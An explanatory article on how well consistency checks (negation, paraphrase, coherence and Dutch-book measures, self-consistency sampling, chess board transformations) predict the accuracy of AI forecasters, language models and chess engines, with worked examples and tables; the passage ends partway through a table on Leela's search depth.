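# How well consistency scores predict accuracy in model evaluations

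## What is a consistency score, and what is it compared with?

A consistency score measures how often, or how badly, an AI model's answers contradict one another. Evaluators can compute it without knowing any of the right answers. That makes it attractive when they can't use the usual method of marking answers against a key, either because no key exists or because nobody will have one for years. Researchers have measured how well the score predicts accuracy, mostly in studies of chess engines, language models that forecast events, and question answering, where the right answers were available.

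If a language model gives an event in 2028 a 30% chance, nobody can check that forecast against the outcome yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 sets of related questions from them, so that evaluators could compare forecasters long before the outcomes are known. In chess, the right answer can be beyond human knowledge. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level, scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Computers have solved endings with a handful of pieces, but for other positions no human knows whether a score of 0.3 should be 0.1. In other cases, the right answers exist but evaluators can't get them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gives the example of finance, where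 confidentiality and compliance rules often keep firms from sharing the answers.

An evaluator can always compare two related answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model should then put Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage at 50% or more. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, however Argentina performs.

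### The parts of a check

Fluri and his co-authors formalize this idea. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their correct answers, which nobody needs to know. A consistency check is a pair of relations P and Q, both of which people can verify, such that whenever P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, Q(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold too. The evaluator finds inputs that satisfy P, gives them to the model f one at a time, and checks whether Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds. If it doesn't, the result is a violation. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call it metamorphic testing.

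In forecasting, "the right answer" can mean the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) or the probability that a perfectly informed forecaster would have stated beforehand. Paleka and colleagues require a consistency check to hold for both meanings. The check that forecasts for an event and its negation sum to one meets this requirement, because the two outcomes are always a 1 and a 0, and any sound pair of probabilities also sums to one.

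Invariance checks, the simplest kind, test whether the answer stays the same after a change that doesn't affect the meaning. Fluri and colleagues asked language models whether the Cavendish variety's share of world banana exports would fall below 50% by 2035, then reworded the question and asked again. In chess, they swapped the two sides' pieces and mirrored the board, which should not change the evaluation for the player to move. Complement checks use negation. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must add up to one.

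Ordering checks apply when one event implies another. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a candidate who might win by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the probability of winning by at least 1% can't be lower. They note that forecasting systems break such rules partly because users typically ask each question separately, so nothing in the second query ties it to the first. More elaborate checks involve conditional probabilities. The chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance that both happen.

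Repeated sampling differs from the other methods because the input stays the same. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that drew 50 answers to each question, and scored each question by the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 40 of the 50 match, the score is 0.8. Researchers call this score self-consistency.

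Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency; researchers tend to define it to suit their task. The survey separates methods that vary the input from methods that resample the output. It also cautions that sampling at a high temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random) can produce answers a model would not normally give, making it look less consistent than it is. Two papers that both report "consistency" may therefore have measured quite different things.

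Even for a single kind of check, evaluators must choose how to measure the size of each violation and how to combine the sizes. For the negation check, Fluri and colleagues measure how far the sum of the two probabilities is from one, then report the average size and the share of violations larger than 0.2. Paleka and colleagues object that this treats a forecaster who answers 50% and 60% the same as one who answers 89% and 1%, because both pairs miss by ten points, though the second seems the worse error. They instead use arbitrage profit, the amount a bettor could guarantee by trading against the stated probabilities. By their formula, the second pair costs the forecaster more than five times as much as the first.

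To compute any of these numbers, an evaluator needs only the list of possible outcomes and the probabilities that the model gave them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) states this explicitly for its own two scores.

### Accuracy, task by task

Researchers evaluate a consistency score by comparing it with a measure of accuracy, which, unlike the score, depends on the truth. For questions with an answer key, accuracy is the share of right answers. When a model answers each question many times, accuracy can mean either the share of samples that are right or whether the majority answer is right. Suppose a model gives answer C 40 times out of 50 and the right answer, B, the other ten times. Its self-consistency is 0.8, the accuracy of its samples is 0.2, and its majority answer is wrong. If it had given B 30 times, its self-consistency would have been lower, at 0.6, but its majority answer would have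 been right. Ding's main measure is whether the majority answer is right, because systems that take a vote among samples return only that answer to the user.

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so forecasting needs something else. The standard choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Code each outcome as 1 or 0, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts. Take three forecasts:

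| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 60% | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |
| 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.41 divided by three, or about 0.14. Lower scores are better, and nearly all of this score comes from the single forecast on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Yuan and colleagues built a forecaster on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, and it scored about 0.15 on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench.

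The lowest expected Brier score is usually above zero, so 0.15 doesn't measure a forecaster's distance from perfection. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when q equals p, which is why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. The second term depends only on the event. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and says so, still scores 0.21 on average. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same questions, or on questions of equal difficulty. A flawless forecaster would commit no consistency violations but would still usually have a Brier score above zero. Yuan and her co-authors point out that we observe only an event's outcome, not its true probability.

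Calibration is a narrower property than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, and doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

Self-consistency can be tested the same way, by grouping the questions by how strongly the samples agreed and plotting the share of majority answers that were right in each group. If agreement is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that agreement overstates correctness. Ding draws such plots but warns against treating the raw share of agreeing samples as a probability. On a question with four options, even a model that guesses at random gives its most common answer about a quarter of the time.

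Chess has nothing comparable for a single evaluation. Observers can measure an engine's playing strength from its results against other players. Rating systems turn those results into a number that rises with wins, and rises more for wins over strong opponents. But a rating describes the engine as a whole, so observers can't use it to tell which of the engine's millions of evaluations were inaccurate.

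### Reading a correlation

Most studies report the link between consistency and accuracy as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation (r) measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's correlation (ρ) is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks of the values, so it depends only on their order.

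Spearman's and Pearson's correlations can differ noticeably. For example, if four forecasters have average violations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 and Brier scores of 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, both measures rank them in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is only about 0.8, because the last forecaster's point is far from the line through the other three.

A high correlation does not mean that two numbers are equal or even close. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that the scores doctors give to images can correlate almost perfectly even when the doctors seldom agree, for instance because one of them always scores higher. So a strong correlation between self-consistency and correctness would not show that self-consistency is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

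The maximum Spearman correlation is also lower when each answer is marked only right or wrong. If half the answers are right and every question has a different consistency score, the correlation is only about 0.87 even when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore stronger in that setting than it looks, though the score is still far from a dependable guide.

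The sign causes more confusion than it should. Violations and Brier scores both measure badness, so a positive correlation between them is good news for anyone who hopes to use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. With other pairs the meaning changes:

| Consistency measure | Accuracy measure | Meaning of a positive correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | More consistent models forecast better |
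| Violations (lower is better) | Chess rating (higher is better) | Stronger engines contradict themselves more |
| Self-consistency (higher is better) | Share of right answers (higher is better) | Answers that the model repeats are more often right |

### Which model, or which answer?

Consistency scores can be compared with accuracy across models or within a single model. Someone choosing the best of several forecasting models for questions about 2028 needs an across-model correlation, in which each data point is a whole model with its average consistency and average accuracy. Paleka and colleagues report correlations of this kind. Someone who has already picked a model may instead want to know which of its answers to act on and which to send to a human expert. That requires a within-model correlation, in which each data point is one question and the same model answers every question, as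 in Ding.

A consistency score can predict which models are more accurate without predicting which of a model's answers are right. Suppose three models have average self-consistency of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and get 80%, 60% and 40% of their answers right. The correlation across models is perfect, but within each model the right and wrong answers could have exactly the same self-consistency. The score would then identify the best model but not help anyone find a model's mistakes. The reverse can also happen. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, constructed data for ten people, measured five times each, in which two quantities correlate at 0.96 within each person but at only 0.13 across the people's averages.

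A correlation across people can even run in the opposite direction from the correlation within one person. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy in mental tasks. People who work faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up makes more errors.

Language models show the same split. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) studied a related signal, the probability that a model assigns to its own complete answer. Across the different questions in a dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be right. There was no consistent link among repeated answers to the same question, and switching to a sampling method that produced more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested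 six language models and found that the models' average stated confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100. Stated confidence was a far better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was correct.

Averaging tends to make across-model correlations look stronger, because errors on single questions partly cancel out. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared scores that AI judges gave to the output of 32 models. The judges' scores correlated at 0.99 when averaged over 100 prompts per model, but at 0.72 on single outputs. Across-model correlations also use far fewer data points. Paleka and colleagues built their forecasters from eight language models, with and without prompts to reason step by step, whereas a within-model study can use hundreds of questions for each model. Few papers report both across-model and within-model comparisons, but *When Agents Disagree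 With Themselves* (2026) does. It ranks AI agents by accuracy and consistency and also compares, for each agent, tasks where repeated runs took the same steps with tasks where they diverged.

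## What does a failed check prove, and what does a passed one show?

A failed check proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, as in the World Cup example, so it sets a minimum on the model's error. A passed check doesn't prove that the answers are right, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. It only lowers the estimated error, by an amount that depends on how often wrong answers pass.

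### The least error a violation proves

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, and the model answers 120 of the pairs inconsistently. Both wordings have the same right answer, so each of those 120 pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. At least 120 of the 2,000 answers, or 6%, are therefore wrong. In general, if a share v of equivalent pairs get different answers, the error rate is at least v/2. In this example, the model may have answered the other 880 pairs all correctly or all wrongly, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

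With more than two variants the bound gets tighter. If a model is asked the same question in several ways and a share m of its replies match the most common answer, at most a share m can be right and at least 1 − m must be wrong, because only one answer is correct. The same holds for repeated samples of one question, so self-consistency sets an upper limit on the samples' accuracy. In the earlier example, where a model answered C 40 times out of 50 and B ten times, the disagreement proves at least ten errors. There were actually 40, because B was right.

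For answers on a numerical scale, a failed check sets a lower bound on the size of the error. If two equivalent chess positions get evaluations that differ by d, at least one evaluation is off by at least d/2. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, where the orientation of the board makes no difference. In 0.09% of them, or roughly 180 positions, Leela's evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.5, so at least one was off by more than 0.25, an eighth of the whole scale.

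### What an incoherent forecast costs

A probability can be slightly wrong, so forecasts need a finer calculation. Suppose a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, and these sum to 1 + δ. Subtracting δ/2 from each gives the nearest pair that sums to 1. This correction lowers the mean Brier score of the two forecasts by exactly δ²/4, whether or not the event happens.

To see why, call the errors of the two forecasts a and b. If the event happens, a = p − 1 and b = q. If it doesn't, a = p and b = q − 1. Either way, a + b = δ. After the repair the errors are a − δ/2 and b − δ/2, and their squares add up to

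a² + b² − δ(a + b) + δ²/2 = a² + b² − δ²/2.

The Brier score falls by an average of δ²/4 across the two forecasts. The same algebra works with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, so the part of the Brier score that comes from the forecaster's error rather than chance is also at least δ²/4.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 45% and 55%, which sum to 100%. This lowers the mean Brier score from 0.305 to 0.3025 if the event happens and from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it doesn't, so the repair is certain to improve the score, but only by 0.0025.

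Real violations can be larger. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, the sum of GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by 0.34 on average, which proves an avoidable loss of at least 0.029 per forecast. GPT-4's sum differed by 0.10, which proves at least 0.0025. For comparison, the GPT-5.1 forecaster described earlier had a Brier score of about 0.15. A negation pair would prove that much avoidable error only if its two probabilities added up to about 1.77 or 0.23. This argument therefore cannot account for most forecasting error.

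The negation pair is a special case of an old theorem. A set of forecasts is coherent if its probabilities could all come from a single distribution. Bruno de Finetti showed that for every incoherent set, there is a coherent one with a better total squared-error score, however events turn out. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the same for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they actually believe. Under these rules, no other set scores better than a coherent one in every possible outcome.

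Their example has two events, E and F, where E can't happen without F. One forecaster gives E 95% and F 55%, which is impossible. Another gives E 60% and F 90%. The total squared errors (lower is better) are:

| Outcome | 60% and 90% (coherent) | 95% and 55% (incoherent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both happen | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Only F happens | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither happens | 1.17 | 1.205 |

Predd and his co-authors assumed in their theorem that the total score is a sum of separate scores for each event. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the result holds without that assumption.

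In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) give a minimum for the gain the theorem guarantees. The minimum is the distance from the stated forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured in the units of the scoring rule. For a negation pair the gain always equals this minimum, but for other checks it can be larger. In the Argentina example, with 50% for winning the World Cup and 40% for surviving the group stage, the nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. Switching to it improves the mean Brier score by 0.0025 if Argentina wins the tournament or goes out in the group stage, and by 0.0525 if Argentina survives the group stage and loses later.

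*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that a partial repair still helps. Moving forecasts to the nearest point that satisfies only some of the rules, such as the negation and ordering rules, improves the total Brier score in every outcome. The theorem covers only the questions in the set, and the repaired forecast may still be bad.

### Two ways to price a violation

The theorem has a counterpart in betting. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities are incoherent exactly when someone who can bet at the matching odds can guarantee a profit. Philosophers and economists call a set of bets that guarantees this profit a Dutch book.

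To turn this into a measure, researchers have to limit the bets, because a bettor who could repeat the same bets at the same prices would make unlimited money. Paleka and colleagues do it by letting the prices move. They treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose prices change as others trade. Someone who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage profit is the most that the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices. For an event with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability q, it is

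V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 50% and 60%, the bettor moves the event's price to about 45% and the negation's to about 55%, and makes about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. The profit equals the amount by which the forecaster was guaranteed to improve its logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, if it had stated the bettor's prices instead. This is the coherence theorem with a different scoring rule. The paper counts a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more, a threshold chosen to match a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

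In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) keep the prices fixed and cap the stakes instead. The bettor can buy or sell bets on any of the events, but the stakes can total at most one. They measure the highest profit per unit of stake that the bettor can guarantee. A computer can find it with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints.

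The worked example uses forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel out, and the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

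This profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount makes the forecast coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof of this known equality. If the bettor knew the true probabilities, the best bet would put the whole stake on the event whose stated probability was furthest from its true one, and the expected profit would be that gap. This profit is smallest when the truth is the coherent forecast closest to the stated probabilities. A minimax theorem then shows that the bettor can guarantee this minimum profit without knowing the truth.

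The measures give quite different pictures of the same forecasts:

| Event and negation | Sum | Guaranteed gain in mean Brier score | Market-maker profit | Linear-program profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 51% | 1.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 50%, 60% | 1.10 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 89%, 1% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
| 70%, 70% | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.174 | 0.2 |

The linear-program profit grows in proportion to the gap. The other two measures grow roughly with its square, so small violations barely affect them. Only the market-maker profit is higher for the third pair than for the second. If one model makes many small violations and another makes a few large ones, an evaluator who averages violations over many questions could therefore rank the two models differently depending on the measure.

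Each of the checks by Paleka and colleagues tests one rule on one small set of questions, while the linear program tests everything that the rules of probability imply for a whole collection of events. The profit it finds never falls as evaluators add events, so two models' profits are comparable only on the same collection. Larger collections are also harder to test. With four ranges of return, Andrews and Sarkar had four possible outcomes for one day but 256 for four days. No efficient test of full coherence is known for arbitrary collections of propositions.

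### A violation does not identify the wrong answer

Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its documentation once included a question and its negation whose probabilities added up to 1.19 instead of 1. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that the answers alone can't show which of the two was wrong. For either question, some pattern of outcomes would make its forecasts perfectly calibrated and leave all the error in the other question's forecasts. Attributing the error to one answer requires outside information, such as evidence that the model handles one type of question well.

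The gain from a repair is also guaranteed only for the set as a whole, and a repair can make a perfect answer worse. One of Kato's constructed forecasters always knows whether an event will happen and correctly answers 0% or 100%, but it answers 50% when asked about the negation. Its two probabilities therefore always add up to 0.5 or 1.5. The repair changes a pair of 0% and 50% to 25% and 75%, and the mean Brier score falls from 0.125 to 0.0625, as the formula implies. But the score for the event itself, which was perfect, worsens from 0 to 0.0625.

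This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. Events it gives a 0% chance never happen, those it gives 100% always happen, and half of those it gives 50% happen. So a model can fail every negation check and still be calibrated. But calibration does require coherence on average. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1.19 on average, its forecasts can't be calibrated on both the events and the negations.

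Kato uses this kind of reasoning to derive minimum values for a model's calibration error without needing the right answers. He computed them for four predictors, including Jev, on two sets of classification questions. One of the eight combinations was dropped after a pilot test, and the minimums for the other seven ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. A minimum of 0.194 means that stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies by at least 19 percentage points on average over the questions. This is a substantial finding, but it doesn't locate the fault.

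### When the deduction fails

Whether a failed check proves an error depends on how the questions are related. A paraphrase can easily change the meaning, and then two different answers may both be right. Paleka and colleagues include an example question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose criteria accept a landing up to the end of December 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title and kept the original criteria for the event, a landing in mid-2030 would make both true. A careful forecaster's probabilities for the two should then add up to more than one.

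Researchers screen for faulty questions. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject sets of questions that didn't fit their intended structure. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand and say they may have missed some bad ones. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, a second model approved 98.8% of the altered questions, but that model could also be wrong. If a share u of the pairs is faulty, a violation rate of v proves only that the error rate is at least (v − u)/2. The correction hardly matters when v is 30% and u is 1%, but if v falls to 2%, half of the apparent violations could come from the evaluator's own mistakes. The quality of the questions will therefore matter more as models improve and violations get rarer.

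Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain why models fail negation checks. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) examined this in simulations where language models expressed opinions about claims. For every model, the gap between complementary answers was larger than the shift caused by rewording. Explicit negation widened the gap for Qwen and Llama but narrowed it for Gemma, and gaps also appeared when both alternatives had affirmative wording. If a model does misread a question, it has still answered it wrongly, so the failed check still proves an error, but the error is in reading rather than judgment.

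Random variation is a different problem because it makes it harder to judge a model's typical answers, which might be coherent even if single answers are not. If a model gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, at least one of those numbers is wrong, but nobody would discard the model for it. To allow for this, Paleka and colleagues use a second measure. They imagine a sound forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. The measure counts a violation only if it is larger than 99% of those this forecaster would produce by chance. Answers of 50% and 59% for an event and its negation pass, while 50% and 60% fail. The choice of 400 sets how strict the test is and does not estimate any real model's noise.

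Noise explains only a small part of the violations that researchers have reported. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times without rewording it, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in their paraphrase test. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of the answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were identical across five runs, so averaging the runs removed little of the incoherence. Rounding doesn't explain the incoherence either, because with answers to four decimal places it can produce a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit of stake, and the average profit was 0.0021.

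Finally, the deduction assumes that each question has one right answer. Fluri and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a forecast influences the event. A widely trusted forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run may cause one, while a forecast of 5% may keep depositors calm. Either forecast can be accurate once published, although the two contradict each other.

### Passing without knowing anything

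Logic alone can't reject a coherent set of forecasts, because some probability distribution makes every one of them exactly right. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that once the linear program finds no guaranteed profit in a model's answers, no further coherence test of the same answers can fail. An evaluator can only ask new questions or wait for the outcomes. Andrews also stresses that the beliefs behind coherent answers could be terrible.

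A forecaster who answers 50% to every question knows nothing about the world. Paleka and colleagues remark that such a forecaster passes three of their ten checks, but the full count is higher. In the table below, F is the stated probability.

| Check | Requirement | If every answer is 50% | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A reworded) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
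| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| AndOr | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | F(A and B) is at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 and at least 0, and no more than F(A) or F(B) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least F(A) and at least F(B), and no more than F(A) + F(B) or 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.5 against 1 | Fail |
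| Cond | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.25 against 0.5 | Fail |
| CondCond | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 0.125 against 0.5 | Fail |
| ExpEvidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |

The constant forecaster passes seven of the ten checks perfectly. On those seven, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models when the paper appeared, exceeded the 0.01 threshold on between 18% and 65% of the question sets. The constant forecaster fails the other three checks, and its violation on Cond is about 0.07, seven times the threshold. Across real models, scores on conditional checks like Cond were among those that tracked accuracy best.

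A forecaster can pass those three with simple arithmetic as well. It could treat every basic question as an independent fair coin flip and calculate the rest, giving 25% for "A and B", 75% for "A or B", and 50% for "B given A". As long as it recognizes how the questions are related, it can pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the events.

At the opposite extreme, Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain of one particular future, in which every stock price rises by exactly 150%. These forecasts are coherent for any collection of events, because each event either includes that future and gets 100%, or doesn't and gets 0%. Every wrong answer gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. This forecaster is perfectly consistent, while the one who always answers 50% is seriously inconsistent but will usually be far more accurate.

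Both types have counterparts in real models. When Dragonevskiy trained small language models to avoid exploitable probabilities, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. In a later experiment, a larger model was near-perfectly coherent but also near-totally confident on most questions. Although training for consistency creates its own incentives, these runs show that a model can have a very low violation score even when it has stopped distinguishing between questions.

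### How much a pass should count

Passing still carries some information if wrong answers fail more often than right ones do. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Take the odds that an answer is wrong and multiply them by

P(pass if wrong) / P(pass if right).

If right answers always pass a check and wrong ones pass 65% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.65. An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong starts at odds of 1 to 4. A pass lowers them to 0.65 to 4, which is a 14% chance. If wrong answers pass as often as right ones, as with negation checks on a forecaster who always answers 50%, a pass doesn't change the odds.

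Several passes in a row would soon make an answer almost certain if each check were a fresh chance to catch the error. But some errors are systematic. A model that has learned a false fact will tend to repeat it in every wording. A simple model of this assumes that a share s of the wrong answers pass every check, and that the rest pass each check independently with probability q. After n passes, the chance that a wrong answer would have survived is s + (1 − s)qⁿ. With an initial error rate of 20% and q = 0.5, the error rate among the surviving answers is:

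| Checks passed | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% | 13.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |

With s = 0.3, the first five checks produce nearly all of the reduction in error, and error never falls below about 7%. If e is the initial error rate, the floor is es / (es + 1 − e). More checks of the same kind can't lower it, but a different kind of check can if it catches some of the errors that the others missed. The value of s therefore matters more than the number of checks. It may well be high, since 60% of the wrong answers in the finance study by Zhang and colleagues had high consistency scores. The table also overstates how well the checks work, because it assumes that right answers never fail. A right answer can fail when the answer it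 is compared with is wrong, which makes a pass less informative.

When a model is sampled repeatedly, what agreement proves depends on how its wrong answers are spread. Suppose the wrong samples divide evenly among L different answers. None of these can have more than 1/L of all the samples, so an answer with a larger share must be right. With two wrong answers, for example, any share above half is proof. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives this rule and estimates the effective value of L on questions where the most common answer was wrong. The medians for different models were between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at roughly 67% to 75%. However, an evaluator without the right answers can't measure L, and if all the errors on a question agree (L = 1), even a unanimous answer may be wrong.

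Passing many consistency checks puts a limit on a model's likely violation rate, but not on its error rate. If a model passes n randomly chosen checks without a violation, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its violation rate on such checks is below about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would pass all n less than 5% of the time. For 300 checks, the limit is about 1%. On paired questions, the error rate is at least half the violation rate, but the violation rate sets no upper limit on it. A model that gave the same wrong answer to both wordings of all 300 questions would also pass every check. The 3/n limit also doesn't apply to checks chosen to expose inconsistencies. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random chess positions with a search guided towards inconsistent ones, they found up to nine times as many severe failures in the same engine.

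## Do stronger chess engines contradict themselves less?

A chess engine that searches longer plays better and contradicts itself less, although the contradictions decrease only slowly. This pattern does not hold between engines of different design. Two engines can score equally well against the same opponent while one fails the same consistency check three times as often as the other.

Chess suits this question because engines are far stronger than people, their games show which engine is better, and even a beginner can verify that two positions are equivalent. But playing strength is only a proxy for accuracy. An engine can choose good moves even when its evaluations are badly wrong, as long as the better move scores higher. Most of the evidence below therefore relates consistency to strength. Endgame tablebases, which contain exact solutions for positions with few pieces, allow a more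 direct test of accuracy.

### Four checks on Leela

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with four checks:

- **Forced moves.** Sometimes a player has only one legal move. Playing it changes nothing about who should win, so the evaluation should stay the same. (Leela scores each position for the player to move, so the sign flips.)
- **Board transformations.** Only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board can't affect the result.
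- **Position mirroring.** The rules treat both colours alike. If White and Black trade places, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended moves.** An evaluation is meant to predict the result under best play, so playing the best move should leave it unchanged.

The last rule holds only approximately. An evaluation is an expected result, and each move removes some uncertainty, so even a good engine's evaluation changes slightly as the game goes on. Fluri and his co-authors estimate this change at around 1/N, where N is the number of single moves left in the game, and don't count such small differences as failures. A large difference means that one of the two evaluations is wrong or that the recommended move was not the best.

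For three of the checks they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for board transformations they generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. Leela examined 400 nodes per evaluation, where a node is roughly one position considered while looking ahead. On its scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed as follows:

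| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, the table uses the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, so each position has more chances to fail. The random positions also look little like the games Leela learned from.

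Most violations are small, but a few matter in play. In one position from a master game, a failed consistency check exposed a losing blunder. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8, but after that move its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

### More search, fewer violations

To vary Leela's strength, Fluri and colleagues changed the number of nodes and repeated the recommended-move check:

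| Nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

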